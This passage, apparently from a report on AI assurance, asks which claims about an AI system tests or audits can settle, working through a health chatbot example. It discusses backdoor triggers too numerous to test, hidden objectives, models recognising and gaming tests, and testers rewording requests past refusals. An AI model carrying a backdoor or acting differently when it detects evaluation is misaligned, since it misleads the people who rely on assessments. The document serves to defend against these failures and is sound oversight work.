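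Inspectors struggled to check the plans. In 2000 and 2001 the department reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations at 44, mostly because the plants had not fully analysed their hazards. At fish plants, the FDA inspected one product line a year, and about half the time that line was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Coglianese and Lazer add that a plant's staff know best where its hidden hazards are, so those hazards are the easiest to leave out of the plan.

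Yet salmonella in meat fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product, after the rules took effect. This is a before-and-after comparison of one industry, so something else may have caused part of the fall. The same doubt applies to Massachusetts, where a law made firms plan reductions in their use of toxic chemicals. The firms cut their use by 41% in the nine years after 1990, but toxic emissions also fell faster than the national average in many nearby states without such a law.

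Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, put general-purpose AI in the bottom right too, because it has so many uses and changes so quickly. They make exceptions for narrow tasks. An AI-assisted braking system can be tested the same way as any other brakes, and a law could require chatbots to give a crisis line number when a user asks how to harm themselves.

Both dimensions of the table concern cost. For AI, an assessor also has to separate claims that are expensive to settle by measuring results from claims that measuring results could never settle. For example, a cheaper laboratory test would help a meat inspector, but no test of a chatbot's answers will show who signed a licence.

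### Seven questions to ask about a claim

The following questions are a proposal based on the cases and the two theories, not an established standard. Their order matters because the answer to the first can rule out behavioural tests, while the answer to the last mostly affects how much evidence to collect.

1. Could two systems with the same outputs differ on the claim? If so, as with data licences, the assessor needs an audit. The question covers every possible input, including those in real use. A model with a backdoor would behave differently from a clean one after the trigger, so a test could reveal it in principle.
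2. Is the failure too rare for affordable trials? By the rule of three, the assessor needs about three divided by the highest acceptable failure rate. The cost includes judging the answers.
3. Can the assessor sample the situations in which people will use the system? This requires something to draw from, such as last year's conversations or a list of each country's rules. Nobody has a list of the triggers an attacker might choose.
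4. Can the product or its maker recognise the test? If so, the assessor can keep the prompts secret, make them resemble real use, or measure real use directly.
5. Does the system change faster than results stay valid? If a test takes three weeks and the company updates its chatbot every week, the results always describe an old version. The assessor then has to check how the company tests its own updates.
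6. Can the assessor check the records against an independent trace? Examples are a publisher's copy of a licence and a log that the company's engineers cannot edit. Auditors can sometimes create a trace. If a company says it deletes conversations after 30 days, the auditor can hold a few that contain invented phrases and search the company's storage for those phrases on day 31.
7. What would a wrong answer cost? A few dozen trials may be enough for a claim that a chatbot is polite. If people could die, the assessor should insist on a lower failure rate and use a second method even where one seems sufficient.

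The answers lead to one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Test | Outputs settle the claim, and the assessor can run enough realistic trials on the current version |
| Audit | Outputs cannot settle the claim, but records that the assessor can verify do |
| Both | Outputs matter, but tests alone leave a gap that evidence about the process can fill |
| Neither | Neither realistic tests nor verifiable records can settle the claim |

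When a claim is assigned to both a test and an audit, the audit is usually a test of a control. For example, if a chatbot changes every week, the assessor tests the current version and then samples earlier updates to check whether staff ran the same test before each release.

If neither a test nor an audit can support a claim, the company has to narrow the claim until one of them can. Stanford HAI distinguishes things one can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, from abstractions such as intelligence. A company that cannot show that its model is intelligent may be able to show that it is accurate at arithmetic. The narrower claim may not be enough for the customer, who then has to restrict how they use the product or do without it.

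For claims about a model, the questions mostly lead to the same answers as Seth and Sankarapu's classification. The questions also cover claims about the company that made the model.

### Example: a health chatbot sold in five countries

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms and medicines. The chatbot operates in five countries and three languages, and the company updated it 50 times last year. A hospital group is considering offering it to patients and asks an assessor to check ten claims.

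| Claim | Outcome | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| The current version refuses at least 99.9% of requests for self-harm instructions | Test | 3,000 requests |
| It recommends urgent care about equally often to men and women with the same symptoms | Test | 1,000 pairs of questions |
| In each country, it breaks the local health rules in fewer than 1% of relevant conversations | Both | 3,600 questions and 60 entries in a table of rules |
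| The company had a licence for every medical book in the training data | Audit | 40,000 titles matched and 300 licences confirmed |
| A doctor reviewed every update last year | Audit | 50 updates |
| Every update met the refusal target before release | Both | 50 sets of results and 15,000 repeated trials |
| Only 12 employees can copy the model's weights | Audit | 200 attempts from other accounts |
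| The model has no backdoor | Neither | A narrower claim |
| The model has no hidden objective | Neither | A narrower claim |
| The chatbot's advice causes at most one death in ten million conversations | Neither | A narrower claim |

#### Refusals and bias

Refusal is a behaviour, so a test can check it, and 3,000 refusals without a failure would support the 99.9% claim. The requests should be written separately and resemble real patients' messages, partly so that the model is less likely to recognise a test. One person could judge the answers in 50 hours, at a minute each. Skilled testers can keep rewording a request, so the assessor should report separately how long they needed to get round the refusals.

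For bias, the assessor can write 1,000 descriptions of symptoms and send each one twice, changing only the patient's sex. Suppose the chatbot's advice differs within 10% of the pairs. The margin of error on the gap between men and women is then

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.10}{1{,}000}} \approx 2 \text{ percentage points}$$

If "about equally" means within three points, an observed gap of up to one point supports the claim. If the questions for men and women are unrelated, the assessor might need 4,800 questions for each sex to get the same margin.

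Auditing the training data would be a poor substitute for testing the model's behaviour. Coglianese and Crum point out that banning racial variables does not stop a model from discriminating, because it can learn from postcodes that correlate with race. Similarly, a developer could remove every mention of sex from its data, and the model might still respond differently to symptoms that are more common in women.

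#### Local rules

If each country has 12 relevant rules, there are 60 country-specific rules and 180 combinations of country, rule and language. Twenty questions for each combination make 3,600 in total, or 720 per country. If none of the 720 produces a failure, the average failure rate in that country is probably below about 0.4%. If a combination fails a tenth of the time, there is an 88% chance that at least one of its 20 questions will produce a failure.

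The assessor also audits the company's table of rules and how staff update it, as with the 4,000 combinations in the earlier example. The table has only 60 entries, so the assessor can compare every one with the law.

#### Licences

Under the first question, this claim goes to an audit. A program can match all 40,000 book titles in the stored training data against the company's list of licences. The auditor then asks publishers to confirm 300 licences chosen at random. If all 300 are genuine, up to 1% of the licences, or 400, could still be false. The company should therefore claim that it has a licence on file for every book and that at least 99% of the licences are genuine. The auditor also has to search the download logs for books that are missing from the stored data.

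#### Updates

An auditor can't reliably tell from the chatbot's answers whether a doctor reviewed an update. With only 50 updates, the auditor can check every approval rather than a sample. The auditor can then compare the list of updates with the live server's log, an independent record of the fingerprint of each version that answered patients. If the log contains 53 different fingerprints, three versions went out without an entry in the list. The auditor should also ask the doctors what they looked at.

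The claim that every update met the refusal target is about behaviour, but the assessor cannot wait for each release and test it. The company therefore runs the 3,000 requests on each update, and the assessor checks that all 50 sets of results exist and that each set predates its release. The assessor also repeats the test on five stored versions chosen at random, which takes 15,000 trials. If the company had falsified ten of the 50 results, the five versions would include at least one of them about 69% of the time. The hospital group might want more than five versions retested, because a false result could put its patients at risk.

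#### Security of the weights

Copying a chatbot's weights does not change how the original behaves, so the assessor has to examine the company's security. The company's list of authorised people shows only who is supposed to have access. To test whether the 200 other employees are kept out, the assessor can use each of their accounts to try to copy a harmless file stored alongside the weights. Testing whether an outsider could break in requires a separate attempt by skilled attackers. These tests cannot rule out an earlier theft, because the thief may have deleted the traces.

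#### Backdoors and hidden objectives

A backdoor's trigger could be any three-word phrase. A 10,000-word vocabulary allows a trillion such phrases, so a million random trials would have a one-in-a-million chance of including the right one. The company can make the narrower claim that only eight named people could edit the training files and that the files still matched their fingerprints when training began. An auditor can check this, but the claim doesn't cover anything an attacker planted in the data before the company downloaded it.

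The claim about hidden objectives fails because a model might recognise the assessor's questions and nobody can list every objective it might have. The company can replace it with a claim about the objective that most worries the hospital group. Suppose the company's owner sells one of three equivalent painkillers. The assessor asks 1,000 realistic questions to which any of the three would be a good answer. If the chatbot recommends the owner's brand at most 36% of the time, the true rate on such questions is probably below 40%. The assessor can repeat the test with questions taken, with patients' consent, from real conversations, which the model is less likely to recognise as a test. The result doesn't show whether the model has other objectives.

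#### Deaths

To support the claim about deaths, a test would need 30 million conversations, none of which led to a death. A doctor who spent a minute judging each conversation would need 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. An audit cannot supply the missing evidence, because nobody knows how to estimate the rate of fatal advice from a developer's working practices.

The company could add a simple filter that shows the local emergency number whenever a message describes one of 40 listed emergencies, such as chest pain or an overdose. By testing 300 messages for each emergency, 12,000 in all, the assessor could show that the filter misses fewer than 1% of messages about each one. The hospital group would still know nothing precise about deaths. It might offer the chatbot only for minor complaints and have staff review a sample of conversations every week.

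### Objections to the criteria

Audits may become a formality. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) cites TrustArc, a company that claimed to verify websites' privacy policies but often made no checks. Certificates can also fail, according to Cihon and colleagues, when a company meets the criteria but the criteria do not achieve their purpose. For instance, all the chatbot maker's engineers might complete a course on patient safety without making the chatbot any safer.

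Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue on similar grounds that certificates for AI should depend on real-world results, because evidence about process shows which steps a company took but not what resulted. That is a good reason to prefer a test wherever one can settle the claim, as the first question does. But for claims about licences or approvals, the customer wants to know about the steps themselves. Cihon and colleagues also cite studies of ISO 14001, a certificate for environmental management. These found that certified companies were more likely to follow the practices it requires, and that companies that followed them had better environmental performance. Well-run companies may be more likely to seek certificates, which could partly explain these results, but the studies are still some evidence that such schemes are not always empty.

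Audits can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Coglianese and Lazer imagine a firm with a 10% chance of finding a change that saves it $1 million. The search is worth $100,000 on average, so the firm will search if it costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance of finding a hazard that the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million to fix, the search loses $100,000 on average and the firm stops looking. An AI developer that must fix or publish every weakness it finds has the same incentive not to look. Auditors can reduce this incentive by checking how hard the company searched and by running some searches themselves.

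Tests can be gamed too. Papakonstantinou and colleagues report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, no longer considers pre-release tests of a model's abilities sufficient by themselves. Secret prompts and data from real use help, and evidence about outcomes may help more. For example, a hospital could compare how quickly patients with heart attacks sought care before and after it introduced the chatbot. A developer would find this evidence hard to fake, but it arrives only after any harm, and a change in ambulance services could have the same effect.

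Two assessors may reach different conclusions about the same claim. One might think the budget allows 54,000 trials of the local rules, enough for 300 per combination, while the other plans for only 3,600. They might also disagree about whether last year's conversations are a fair guide to next year's. Each assessor must still make these judgements, but has to state them when answering the questions. The hospital group can then see whether the assessors disagree about the budget or the forecast, and ask how the conclusion would change under the other assumption.

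Better tools will move some claims from one outcome to another. Where doctors now have to read the answers, accurate AI judges would make many more trials affordable, much as near-infrared sensors did for checking the dose of tablets. Studies of model internals may eventually make some claims about hidden objectives testable. Seth and Sankarapu describe a study in which researchers could see a model's intention to refuse a request collapse partway through its reasoning, before anything appeared in its answer. They also report that Google DeepMind has moved away from the most ambitious attempts to work out how models function, so customers can't count on such tools arriving soon.

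A claim assigned to testing may later need an audit. A refusal test that is reliable today will become less reliable if the next model is better at recognising tests. An assessor should therefore date each assignment, record the tools and access it relied on, and go through the questions again when the model or the tools change.
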